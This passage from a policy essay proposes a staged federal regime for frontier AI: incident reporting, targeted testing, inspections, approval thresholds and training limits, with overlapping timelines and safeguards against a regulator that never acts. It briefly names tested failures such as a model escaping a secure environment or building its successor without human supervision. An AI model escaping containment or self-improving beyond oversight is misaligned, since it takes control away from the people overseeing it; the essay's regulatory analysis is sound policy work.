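In the staged version, the regulator would start with incident reports. Companies could not easily object to telling the government what they already tell California, and the reports would show which failures were common. The regulator would then choose tests for those failures, so that it could explain to a judge why it tested for, say, escapes from a secure environment. Inspectors would go first to companies whose test results did not match their reports, and the mismatch would also give the regulator grounds for a warrant.

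Only models that crossed a stated threshold in those tests would need approval. The regulator would limit training only if approved models kept causing serious incidents, or if a model could do most of the work of building its successor without human supervision. By then the regulator could tell a court what the milder controls had achieved and where they had failed.

A major federal rule usually takes about four years, so issuing five in succession would take about 20 years. Even if Congress set a 180-day deadline for each, as the FRONTIER Act does for its first rules, the last would arrive after two and a half years. Models went from the UK institute's easiest network to its hardest in less than a third of that time.

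The stages therefore have to overlap. Congress could grant all five powers in one statute, along with a limited emergency power to stop a model. Reporting and the emergency power would start at once, and testing and inspection would follow together within months. Approval and training limits would depend on triggers instead of dates, so they would start sooner if the danger arrived sooner.

A staged plan can also stall. A new president could appoint a regulator who never declares that a model has crossed the threshold, just as the FTC's leaders after 1981 left most of its rulemaking power unused. Companies would then come to treat reporting as the whole system. Congress could guard against this by requiring approval automatically once a published test result passed the threshold, unless the regulator explained in writing why the model was safe. Judges could review that explanation much more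 easily than a failure to act.
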